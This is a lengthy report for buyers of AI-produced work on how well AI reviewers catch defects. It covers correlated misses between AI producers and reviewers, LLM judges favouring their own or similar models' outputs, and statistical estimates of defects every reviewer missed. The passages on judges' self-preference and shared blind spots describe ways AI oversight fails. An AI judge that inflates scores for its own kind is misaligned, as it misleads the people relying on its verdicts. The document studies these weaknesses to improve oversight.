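Dividing a document among reviewers can therefore raise overall recall while hiding conflicts between sections, which a buyer cares about most. Suppose a contract has 30 defects that are visible within one section and 10 conflicts between sections. One reviewer with the whole contract finds half of each kind, or 20 in all. Five reviewers who each read one part together find 70% of the first kind but only 10% of the second, or 22 in all. The divided review finds two more defects overall but misses nine of the ten conflicts between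 sections, while the single reviewer misses five.

Merging can also lose information that a worker already had. In one of Fukui's runs on the license agreement, a copy's private notes compared several distant sections and observed that they all favored the same party. The final report flagged none of the four contradictions. (A later section covers reports that confidently approve defective work.)

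The code a reviewer needs may even be in a different repository. In March 2026, Anthropic shipped a bug that made its coding tool, Claude Code, keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the bug involved the interaction of several systems and passed human review, automated review and testing. When Anthropic later ran its code reviewer on the same changes with access to the other repositories it needed, the reviewer found the bug using Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. This is only one bug, but it suggests that a reviewer may need both the right material and a strong enough model.

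### Citations to documents that someone has replaced

A clause can quote a regulation or standard accurately and still be wrong because a newer version has replaced it. To catch this, a reviewer needs the newer document or a record of replacements. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what happens when that record has gaps. Their main test used 48 internet technical standards that had been replaced, because the publisher keeps an exact record of replacements. They also tested Indian rules on rooftop solar power, but human checkers disagreed with the answer key on 18 of 60 cases, so those results are weak evidence about legal work.

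Each reviewer judged an answer that cited a replaced standard as current. It received the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, but the abstracts did not say that one had replaced the other. In some runs, the reviewer also received a line from the record. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, which left 24 of the old standards wrongly listed as in force. A catch counted only if the reviewer gave replacement as the reason.

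| Reviewer | Texts only (of 48) | Texts and correct record (of 48) | 24 deleted entries: texts only | 24 deleted entries: texts and damaged record | 24 deleted entries: damaged record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 48 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 48 | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 48 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 47 | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Plain lookup in the record | not applicable | 48 | not applicable | 0 | 0 |

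With a correct record, the AI reviewers caught almost everything, but so did a simple lookup without AI. With the damaged record, all four did much worse than they had with no record, even though they still had both documents. In most of the misses, the reviewer reported no findings. Deleting a different set of entries gave a similar result, and so did changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded".

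Warning the reviewers that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. With the texts alone, the reviewers had wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. The correct record eliminated these errors for every model except Claude. When the warning was added, GPT-5.5 and Gemini again made as many as they had with the texts alone.

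Keeping the two checks separate would avoid most of the harm from the damaged record. If a program looks up the record and the AI reviews only the texts, the lookup catches the 24 replacements still on record and the AI catches many of the others. Together they would catch 47 of 48 with GPT-5.5 or Gemini, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. When the AI received the damaged record directly, GPT-5.5 caught 33, Gemini 25, Claude 33 and Gemma 23. The separate checks would still produce the text-only review's false alarms, so someone would need to look at each case where the two checks disagree.

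These catches were probably easier than most in contract work. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new standards had nearly identical titles, whereas an amendment to a supply contract may look nothing like the original agreement. Of the other 15 pairs, Claude caught seven and Gemma caught two.

### What to give a reviewer and how to divide long work

If a document fits in the model's context window, at least one reviewer should get all of it, along with its schedules, any amendments and the buyer's requirements. Other reviewers can then check individual sections more closely. Code reviewers should likewise have access to any code that calls the changed functions, including code in other repositories.

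Splitting a review among several reviewers by question is safer than splitting it by page. One reviewer can follow liability through the entire contract while another follows dispute resolution and so sees both the arbitration clause and the court clause. Narrow questions also make omissions easier to notice, as the earlier sections on contracts and research papers described.

Some deliveries are too long for one reviewer and have to be divided. Overlapping the parts slightly helps little. Xu and colleagues found that it brought mixed and mostly marginal benefits, and it can't connect clauses that are forty pages apart. It is better to decide in advance what information the final comparison will need. For example, if a list is divided among several workers to find its second-smallest number, each worker has to return its two smallest numbers, because the two smallest overall might be in the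 same part. For a contract, each reviewer could list every amount, deadline, defined term and dispute forum in its part, even those that look correct. A final reviewer could then compare the lists and reread the clauses that seem to conflict.

A reviewer who sees only one part can also report problems conditionally. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model that sees one function describes a possible flaw and when it would be real. For the billing software, a finding might be that a customer will pay twice if the calling code retries after a timeout. Someone with access to the calling code can then check that one condition.

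The seeding test described earlier can expose a product that divides documents without comparing the parts. Such a product may find most of the seeded defects that are visible within one section but almost none that depend on two.

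## Whether AI producers and AI reviewers make the same mistakes

Suppose the contractor used an AI model to write the billing software, and the model had learned the false idea that the payment company ignores duplicate requests. It would write code that retries a payment without checking whether the first attempt went through. If the buyer's AI reviewer had learned the same false idea, it would approve that code.

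The buyer needs to know how likely the reviewer is to miss the defects this producer makes. An ordinary recall figure can be a poor guide to that. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of careless slips, such as a wrong variable, but 90% of defects caused by a misconception it shares with the producer. On a test with 90 slips and 10 defects from shared misconceptions, it misses 27 of the 100. If a delivery contains 10 of each, it misses 11 of the 20, or 55%.

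### The formula for shared misses

Correlated misses are misses that two reviewers, or a producer and a reviewer, share more often than chance predicts. Let a and b be the shares of defects that reviewers A and B miss. If their misses are independent, both miss a × b. The correlation r measures how far the real figure is from that:

r = (share both miss − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

An r of 0 means that the misses are independent, and an r of 1 means that the two reviewers miss exactly the same defects. Rearranging the formula gives the joint miss rate:

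share both miss = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

If each reviewer misses 40%, this comes to 16% + r × 24%.

| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of A's misses that B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 34% | 15% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

The formula also works for a producer and a reviewer. Let a be the share of possible mistakes that the producer makes, and b the share that the reviewer would miss. Dividing the joint rate by a gives the chance that the reviewer misses a mistake the producer has made:

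b + r × √(b(1 − b) × (1 − a) / a)

Suppose an AI producer makes 10% of the possible mistakes and an AI reviewer would miss 40% of them. If the two are independent, the reviewer misses 40% of the mistakes the producer makes. A correlation (r) of 0.2 between making a mistake and missing it raises that share to 69%. Even a weak correlation matters when the producer makes few mistakes, because those few are then mostly ones the reviewer would miss.

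Two reviewers can have correlated misses without sharing any false ideas, because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the easy half of the defects and 90% of the hard half, and that whether one finds a given defect has no effect on whether the other does. Each misses 50% of all defects, but both miss the same 41%, compared with the 25% expected if their misses were uncorrelated. The correlation between their misses (r) is therefore 0.64.

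### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting system picks the majority answer. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a missile-defense problem. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and all 27 were right more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*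 (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these shared faults. One explanation they suggested was that testing removes individual slips but leaves common misconceptions. If so, the defects that remain after a producer has tested its work may be harder for a reviewer to find than the average mistake.

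In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

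A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

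Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as to models. But pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

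In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adjusted their measure of model similarity for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If the actual figure is 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this similarity equals r in the formula above. The paper's measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model gives each answer.

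Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

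Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, came closer to the buyer's situation by having models check complete solutions to puzzles, mathematics problems and factual questions. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Checking across families therefore improved results most, and self-checking improved them least.

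Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little from checking their own work separately because they already check it while solving the problem. The Qwen3 model family showed signs of doing so in 96% of its answers. The remaining mistakes would then be the ones those checks missed.

### Whether reviewers favor their own work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own work too highly. It differs from a shared blind spot because a judge may be able to recognize a flaw and still score the work generously.

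The evidence conflicts on how strongly AI judges favor their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names gives little protection. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference in blind judgments once the task was less affected by writing style. Judges did, however, give higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as someone else's, whether or not the labels were true.

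Some apparent self-preference may reflect hard questions. A judge that can't solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer, but it might pick a comparable model's wrong answer just as often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that only the difference between those two rates should count as bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was stronger when a judge recognized an output as its own, especially on programming problems. A buyer can easily remove model names from a delivery, but a model may still recognize its own style.

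### Different designs with the same errors

A reviewer built differently might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* by comparing two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The decision models give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The comparison used 5,003 judgments of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

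For Jev's 84 most confident errors on rating scales, 96% of the three language models' 252 answers repeated the error. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have repeated it, based on how often each model gave the same wrong rating to similar items. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated nearly all of Jev's errors.

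Some of these "errors" may be reasonable opinions. Several people had rated the item in 72 of Jev's most confident errors, and they disagreed with one another in 62 of those cases. Looking only at the most confident errors also overstates the overlap. Across all of Jev's errors, the other models repeated the mistake 9 to 34 percentage points more often than they would have if the models' errors were independent, depending on the set of texts.

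Shared errors also limit the accuracy gained from a common way to save money, in which a cheap reviewer decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a better one. In the tests, this lowered costs, but with the inexpensive models it improved accuracy over the best single reviewer by at most 2.7 points. The better reviewer never sees the cheap one's confident errors, and it would usually have repeated them anyway.

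### Adding a reviewer from another company

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well pairs of reviewers catch defects. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, and five errors were then planted in each of the 30. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the work in ten set-ups, for a total of 900 sessions.

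Claude reviewed its own work about as well in the conversation where it had written it (average F1 of 27.1%) as in a new session (28.6%), and the difference could easily be chance. Asking it to review the work again in the same conversation lowered F1 to 21.7%.

Adding a different model seemed to help more. The table shows how many of the 150 planted errors each combination found.

| Reviews | Errors found |
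|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 (56.7%) |

A single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews, so the mixed pair may have done better partly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, but the difference was not statistically significant. Song could not separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a better one. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude even though it came from another company.

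There are also serious problems with the data:

- The 360 same-model sessions have no raw output. Song excluded one set of 30 because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.
- A program matched findings to errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It could give credit for a comment on the right line about the wrong problem.
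- The answer key was in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews used for the comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's catches.
- Claude's three sets of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors. The table uses the best set for the mixed pair, and across all the sets mixed pairs found 45% to 57%.

The test also provides little evidence about a producer's own misconceptions. According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors itself, and a model that can plant an error on request can presumably recognize it as one. If Claude believed something false about payment software, it would not have planted that belief as an error. This may partly explain why Claude had a higher F1 than any other reviewer on the code it had written, while GPT-5.4 did better on the tutorials.

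### Different catches and shared misses

Song's result looks more encouraging than those of Kim, Goel and their colleagues, but the findings are compatible, because two reviewers can each catch errors the other misses and still share more misses than chance predicts. Of the 150 errors in Song's study, Claude and GPT-5.4 both caught 35, only one of them caught another 50, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses (r) was about 0.31.

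Two reviewers can catch mostly different defects and still share blind spots. Suppose a contract has 100 defects, 40 of which neither reviewer can find, perhaps because they are missing clauses. Each reviewer finds 30 of the other 60 at random, so together they find about 45, of which 15 are found by both. The reviewers look very different because only a third of the defects they find overlap, but about 55 defects are missed by both, compared with 49 if their misses were independent.

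Suppose a tester builds the answer key from the reviewers' own findings. The key has 45 entries and omits every defect that both reviewers missed, so it can't show shared misses. Measured against this key, the reviewers' misses appear to be *negatively* correlated, with an r of −0.5, although the true r is about 0.29.

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models check tests of AI agents for unclear instructions, wrong reference solutions and faulty grading. Experts had separately corrected 50 bioinformatics tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided those corrections into 24 issues. The five models together identified 20 of the issues, and the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13.

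Pooling the models therefore helped a great deal, but all five failed to identify four issues. If their misses had been independent, with the same detection rates, all five would have missed about one. The numbers are small, and at least one model partly noticed three of the four. Someone would also have to read the pooled list of 383 findings, including duplicates. Keeping only the issues that three or more models identified would have left 11, fewer than the best model found alone.

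For a different set of tasks, the answer key consisted of 12 defects that the audit itself had found and the tasks' authors had confirmed. Together, the five models found 11 of them, and all 12 when they could also see programs that AI agents had written for the tasks. The confirmation shows that the 12 defects are real, but not how many others all five models missed.

### Choosing a second reviewer

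A weaker reviewer can be the better addition if its misses differ enough from those of the current reviewer. If the current reviewer misses 40% of defects, adding one that also misses 40% leaves 28% undetected when the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Adding one that misses 50% leaves about 22% when the correlation is 0.1. Different misses can't make up for very low recall, since a reviewer that misses 80% would leave 32% undetected even if its misses were independent of the current reviewer's.

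The buyer can estimate r from the seeding test described earlier by counting the seeds that both reviewers miss. If each reviewer misses 16 of 40 seeds, including 11 that both miss, r is about 0.48. With so few seeds, the true value could be from roughly 0.2 to 0.7.

Seeded defects may not resemble the mistakes that the producer's AI model makes, so it is useful to test reviewers on past deliveries too. The buyer can collect defects that the current reviewer missed and that were discovered later, then run each candidate reviewer on the original work. The share of these defects that a candidate finds directly estimates what it would add, at least for the kinds of defect that are eventually discovered.

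The candidate review methods should include checks that don't rely on a language model's judgment. For example, running billing software with a payment server that responds late will expose a double charge caused by the delay, even if every available model has learned the same false idea.

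## Estimating the defects that every reviewer missed

When two reviewers check the same delivery separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many defects both missed. The less their lists overlap, the more defects probably remain. This method, called capture-recapture, needs no planted defects, but its estimates are too low when the reviewers share blind spots.

### From animals to software inspections

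Capture-recapture and fault seeding come from the same method of counting fish. In capture-recapture, one reviewer's findings serve as the tagged fish and the other's as the second catch.

Basin proposed using capture-recapture for software in 1973, with two testers, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). Eick and colleagues (1992) at Bell Labs applied it to software inspections, where several people read a design separately before meeting to discuss it. Nobody knew how many defects those designs contained, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said they did.

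Let n1 and n2 be the numbers of defects that the two reviewers find, m the number they both find, and N the unknown total. If the second reviewer finds the same share of the first reviewer's defects as of all defects, then:

m / n1 = n2 / N, and therefore N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose reviewer A finds 24 real defects in the billing software, reviewer B finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 24 × 20 / 12 = 40. The reviewers have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different defects, so they missed about 8.

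Looking at what A missed gives the same answer. A found 12 of B's 20 defects and missed 8. A also found 12 defects that B missed. If A's ratio of hits to misses is the same among all the defects B missed, then A missed 8 of those too, so neither reviewer found those 8. The estimate is imprecise because of chance. A rough 95% interval for the total number of defects runs from 34 to 55, which leaves between 2 and 23 that both reviewers missed.

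Suppose the software also contains 20 defects that neither reviewer can see, perhaps because both models review the code as if the payment company ignored duplicate requests. A still finds 24 defects and B finds 20, with 12 found by both. The estimate is still 40, but the true total is now 60, so 28 defects remain unfound instead of 8. The interval around the estimate doesn't include this error, because it accounts only for chance.

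Two reviewers, A and B, produce three counts: the defects found by A alone, by B alone and by both. These can't determine all four unknowns (the total number of defects, each reviewer's recall and the correlation between their misses). The capture-recapture formula gives an answer only if the correlation is assumed to be zero, and more data of the same kind would not show whether that assumption is wrong.

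### What the formula assumes

The table shows the assumptions and how breaking them would change the estimate of 40 in the original example.

| Assumption | How AI review might break it | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers check the same version | The producer fixes A's findings before B starts | None, since no findings overlap |
| The buyer matches findings correctly | The reviewers describe two shared defects so differently that they count as four | 48 |
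| Every finding is real | Each reviewer adds four false findings, all different | 56 |
| The reviewers work independently | B reads A's report and repeats six defects it would have missed | 35 |
| All defects are equally easy to find | Both reviewers find the obvious defects and miss the subtle ones | Too low |

False findings do not always raise the estimate by much. If both reviewers raise the same four false alarms, the estimate is 28 × 24 / 16 = 42, and the four false alarms count as defects found.

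The formula works even when A finds twice as many defects as B, provided that neither finds some defects more easily than others. If the same defects are hard for both, the estimate is too low. In the earlier example, where each reviewer finds 90% of the easy defects but only 10% of the hard ones, each finds 50 of the 100 defects and they share about 41, so the estimate is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together they have found 59 different defects, which suggests that 2 are left when the real number is 41.

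Specialization instead makes the estimate too high. If one reviewer looks mainly for security flaws and the other for calculation errors, their lists will overlap little even if together they have found nearly everything.

### Formulas for small overlaps and larger panels

Chapman's correction deals with small numbers:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In the billing example it gives about 39. It also gives an answer when the lists do not overlap, although that answer may mean little.

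With three or more reviewers, the estimate can take some account of differences in difficulty. The jackknife works out how many findings the panel would lose without each reviewer in turn. If k reviewers find D different defects, and f1 of those were found by only one reviewer, the simplest version is:

N = D + f1 × (k − 1) / k

Suppose four reviewers find 40 defects, 16 of which only one of them noticed. The estimate is 40 + 16 × 3/4 = 52.

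Chao's lower bound also uses f2, the number of defects that exactly two reviewers found. Many defects with one finder and few with two suggest that others had none. The usual formula is:

N ≥ D + f1² / (2 × f2)

For a small panel, the added part should also be multiplied by (k − 1) / k. If 8 of the 40 defects had exactly two finders, the formula adds 16 without this factor and 12 with it. A group of very hard defects can add almost nothing to f1 or f2, so the result is a minimum, but only if the reviewers are about equally able.

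*Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (Chun, 2006) uses the correlations among several inspectors instead of assuming that they detect errors independently. In a numerical analysis, this method did better than models that assume independence. But a defect that no reviewer can detect doesn't affect the observed counts, and so doesn't affect the correlations between them.

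Another method doesn't require matching findings, which helps when two AI reviewers describe the same problem in different words. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) uses only the number of defects each inspector reports in each of many items. If both counts rise and fall together from item to item, the inspectors are probably detecting many of the same defects. This method needs much more data than matching does. In simulations with 100 items averaging 10 defects each, the simpler version of the estimate was typically off by about 2.5 defects per item. It also assumes that defects occur at the same average rate in every item. If some deliveries are much worse than others, that alone will make both counts rise together, and the estimate will be too low.

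### Tests with human inspectors

Briand and colleagues tested six estimators on inspections at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Six to eight professionals had separately read each of eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers formed every possible team of two to six inspectors, applied the estimators to each team's findings, and compared the results with the true number of defects. The table shows the median error for three of the estimators.

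| Estimator | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes equal inspectors and equal defects | −36% | −28% |
| Allows inspectors to differ (n1 × n2 / m for two) | −45% | −34% |
| Jackknife, which allows defects to differ | −52% | −28% |

Briand and colleagues considered a typical error above 20% too large to be practical. They concluded that no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and recommended the jackknife for four or more. Chao's estimators had smaller typical errors but were occasionally far off. With three inspectors, the worst estimate in the study was 15 times the true number of defects.

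Briand and colleagues tried to correct for the usual shortfall by multiplying each new estimate by a factor based on past work, but this failed. Although the correction brought the median error close to zero, the estimates were too high for some documents and still far too low for others. With two inspectors, it also made the variance of the errors two to four times as large.

In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) asked how often an estimate would lead to the right decision on whether to inspect a document again. They simulated 48 combinations of inspectors and defects, with 30 defects per document and 1,000 inspections per combination. A document passed if, by the estimate, the inspectors had found at least 57% of its defects, or 70% under a stricter rule.

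Chapman's formula did best overall, but it often led to the right decision less than 70% of the time. Two of the combinations show how much its accuracy depended on how hard the defects were to find. In both, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding each easy defect. When all 30 defects were easy, the median error was zero and the decision under the 57% rule was always right. When 20 of the 30 were hard, and each inspector had only an 8% chance of finding each hard one, the two inspectors together found 41% of the defects on average. The document nearly always needed another inspection, but the formula led to the right decision in only 2% of cases because the inspectors kept finding the same easy defects.

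Larger panels help, though few buyers could assemble one as large as that in *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008), which used data from 73 inspectors. The study found that estimators based on sample coverage suited inspections better than the jackknife did. Sample coverage is the share of the total chance of detection that belongs to defects already found. Most earlier evaluations had instead recommended the jackknife, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They also noted a need for more reports of how the method worked in practice.

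### Checking the estimate against AI reviewers

No published study appears to have tested capture-recapture on AI reviewers' findings where the true number of defects is known, but Song's data allow a simple check. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The basic formula estimates the total as 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors. That would mean the two models together had missed 17, when they had actually missed 65.

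That is only one pair of reviewers, and the data have the problems described earlier. But the shortfall of 32% is about what the correlation between their misses (r) of 0.31 would produce. If p and q are the two reviewers' recall rates, the estimate as a share of the true total is roughly:

pq / (pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)))

For two reviewers with 60% recall, a correlation of 0.25 between their detections lowers the estimated total to 86% of the true total, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 75%. The error is proportionally much larger for the number of defects left. With 100 defects and a correlation of 0.5, the reviewers together find 72, and the formula gives an estimate of 3 remaining when 28 actually do.

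The few published uses of the method with AI do not test it. Calboreanu (2026), in *Context Engineering*, applied Chapman's formula to a process that included an AI auditor. One set of findings was empty and the other had 12 entries, so the formula gave 1 × 13 / 1 − 1 = 12. Chapman's formula always returns the length of the other list when one is empty, so the result gives no information about what both missed. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) uses a version of Chao's formula, but to check whether a list of categories is complete. For one set, it estimated that two categories were missing.

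### A panel of AI models on real code

*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) uses data from a software team's ordinary work. From April to June 2026, the team had two to four AI models review its code separately. Each model reviewed the code once, then had to challenge and revise its own report. The analysis covers 18 pieces of work with 154 confirmed defects, and eight model versions from five companies.

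Seven of the eight versions found between 47% and 64% of the confirmed defects in the work they reviewed, and Gemini 3.1 found 15%. More than half of the defects had only one finder:

| Models that found the defect | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 43 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 |

Stone did not estimate how many defects no model found. As an illustration, Chao's usual formula gives 87² / (2 × 43), or about 88 more, for a total of at least 242. If that total were right, the models together would have found 64% of the defects. GPT-5.5's recall would fall from 60% of the confirmed defects to about 38% of all defects, assuming the missed ones were spread evenly over the work.

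One reason the figure of 88 is unreliable is that the panels were small. When only two models review a piece of work, at most two can find any given defect, so small panels push defects into the top two rows of the table. Applying the small-panel factor for two to four models reduces 88 to between 44 and 66.

Even 44 may be too high as a minimum, because the models differed in ability. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, when one inspector found 81% of the defects and the other 9%, Chao's estimate was typically more than four times the true number. Gemini's low recall could therefore have inflated the estimate for the work it reviewed.

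The answer key is another weak point. Claude drafted it and a person checked it, but Claude was also one of the reviewers. AI agents recorded which model had found which defect, with spot checks of the important claims. Stone found and corrected one case in which the agents had given a company's models too little credit. Small errors of this kind can change the estimate substantially. If ten of the defects with one recorded finder really had two, the usual formula would estimate 56 missed defects instead of 88.

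The true number of defects would be higher if the models all missed some of the same ones. The vast majority of confirmed defects came from the models' own findings, so defects that every model missed would not appear in the table. Stone reports that some defects got past the panel and reached production, but the study does not count them.

Stone's coverage figures can also look more reassuring than they should. On average, one company's models accounted for 34% of the 154 defects, two companies' for 57%, and all five for 100%. The 100% figure is true almost by definition, and the 34% is low partly because the 154 defects include some in work that a given company's models never reviewed.

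### Testing the estimate with planted defects

A buyer can measure how much shared misses distort the estimate by planting a known number of defects and applying capture-recapture to those defects alone to estimate their number. Suppose the buyer plants 40 defects and two reviewers each find 24 of them, including 19 that both find. The formula gives 24 × 24 / 19, or about 30, which is a quarter too low, so its estimate for natural defects is probably too low as well.

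The seeds also give a better estimate than capture-recapture, which suggested that the reviewers missed 8 defects. Together, the reviewers found 29 of the 40 seeds, or 72.5%. If they also found 32 natural defects, as in the billing example, the natural total is about 32 / 0.725 = 44, so they missed about 12. The 95% interval for the share of seeds found implies that they missed between about 6 and 24.

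This test also needs the seeded defects spread over many copies. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested older models on files with different numbers of security flaws. In C code, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when each file had one, 55% when each had three and 39% when each had nine. If two reviewers both stop after listing the most obvious defects, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low.

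If all the planted defects are easy to find, both reviewers may find nearly all of them. Capture-recapture will then estimate the number of planted defects almost correctly but still greatly underestimate the number of natural ones. Planting also can't test for a type of defect that nobody thought to include.

Without seeded defects, a high estimate is more useful than a low one. If two reviewers of similar scope share only a few confirmed findings, and someone has checked which findings match, many defects probably remain and another review is worth paying for. Heavy overlap produces a low estimate, but it could mean either that the work is nearly clean or that both reviewers see only the easy defects, and the formula can't distinguish these cases.

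## When an AI approval gives buyers false assurance

A buyer can't estimate how many defects the AI reviewer missed in every delivery, and often has only its verdict to go on. False assurance is more confidence in accepted work than the reviewer's actual detection rate justifies. It can arise because the buyer treats a lack of findings as proof that the work has no defects, because people check less carefully after a machine has checked, or because the supplier has tuned the work to pass the review.

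### What an approval is worth

Suppose 300 of a supplier's 1,000 deliveries are defective. The buyer's AI reviewer flags 70% of the defective ones and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Sound | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

Of the 720 approved deliveries, 90 are defective, or 12.5%. In general, if a share d of deliveries is defective and the reviewer flags a share r of the defective ones and f of the sound ones, then:

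defective share of approved work = d(1 − r) / (d(1 − r) + (1 − d)(1 − f))

The same AI approval gives less assurance when the supplier delivers defective work more often. If 60% of deliveries are defective, a third of the approved ones are too, compared with 1.7% if only 5% of deliveries are defective.

The table treats each delivery as either sound or defective, but a delivery may have several defects. If it has five, and the reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, it will find all five only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If the supplier then fixes every defect it found and the buyer accepts the result, 83% of such deliveries will still contain at least one defect.

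In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Depending on the model and its effort setting, the reviewers approved 45% to 78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones.

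About 16.7% of the Django changes that pass the benchmark's tests are wrong. According to Shen and colleagues, accepting only the changes that the best review set-up approved would lower that to 8.8%, compared with 14.3% for the weakest set-up. The true benefit may be larger, because the stricter test may demand something the original request did not for 32 of the 55 wrong changes. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of review to decide which changes to let through.

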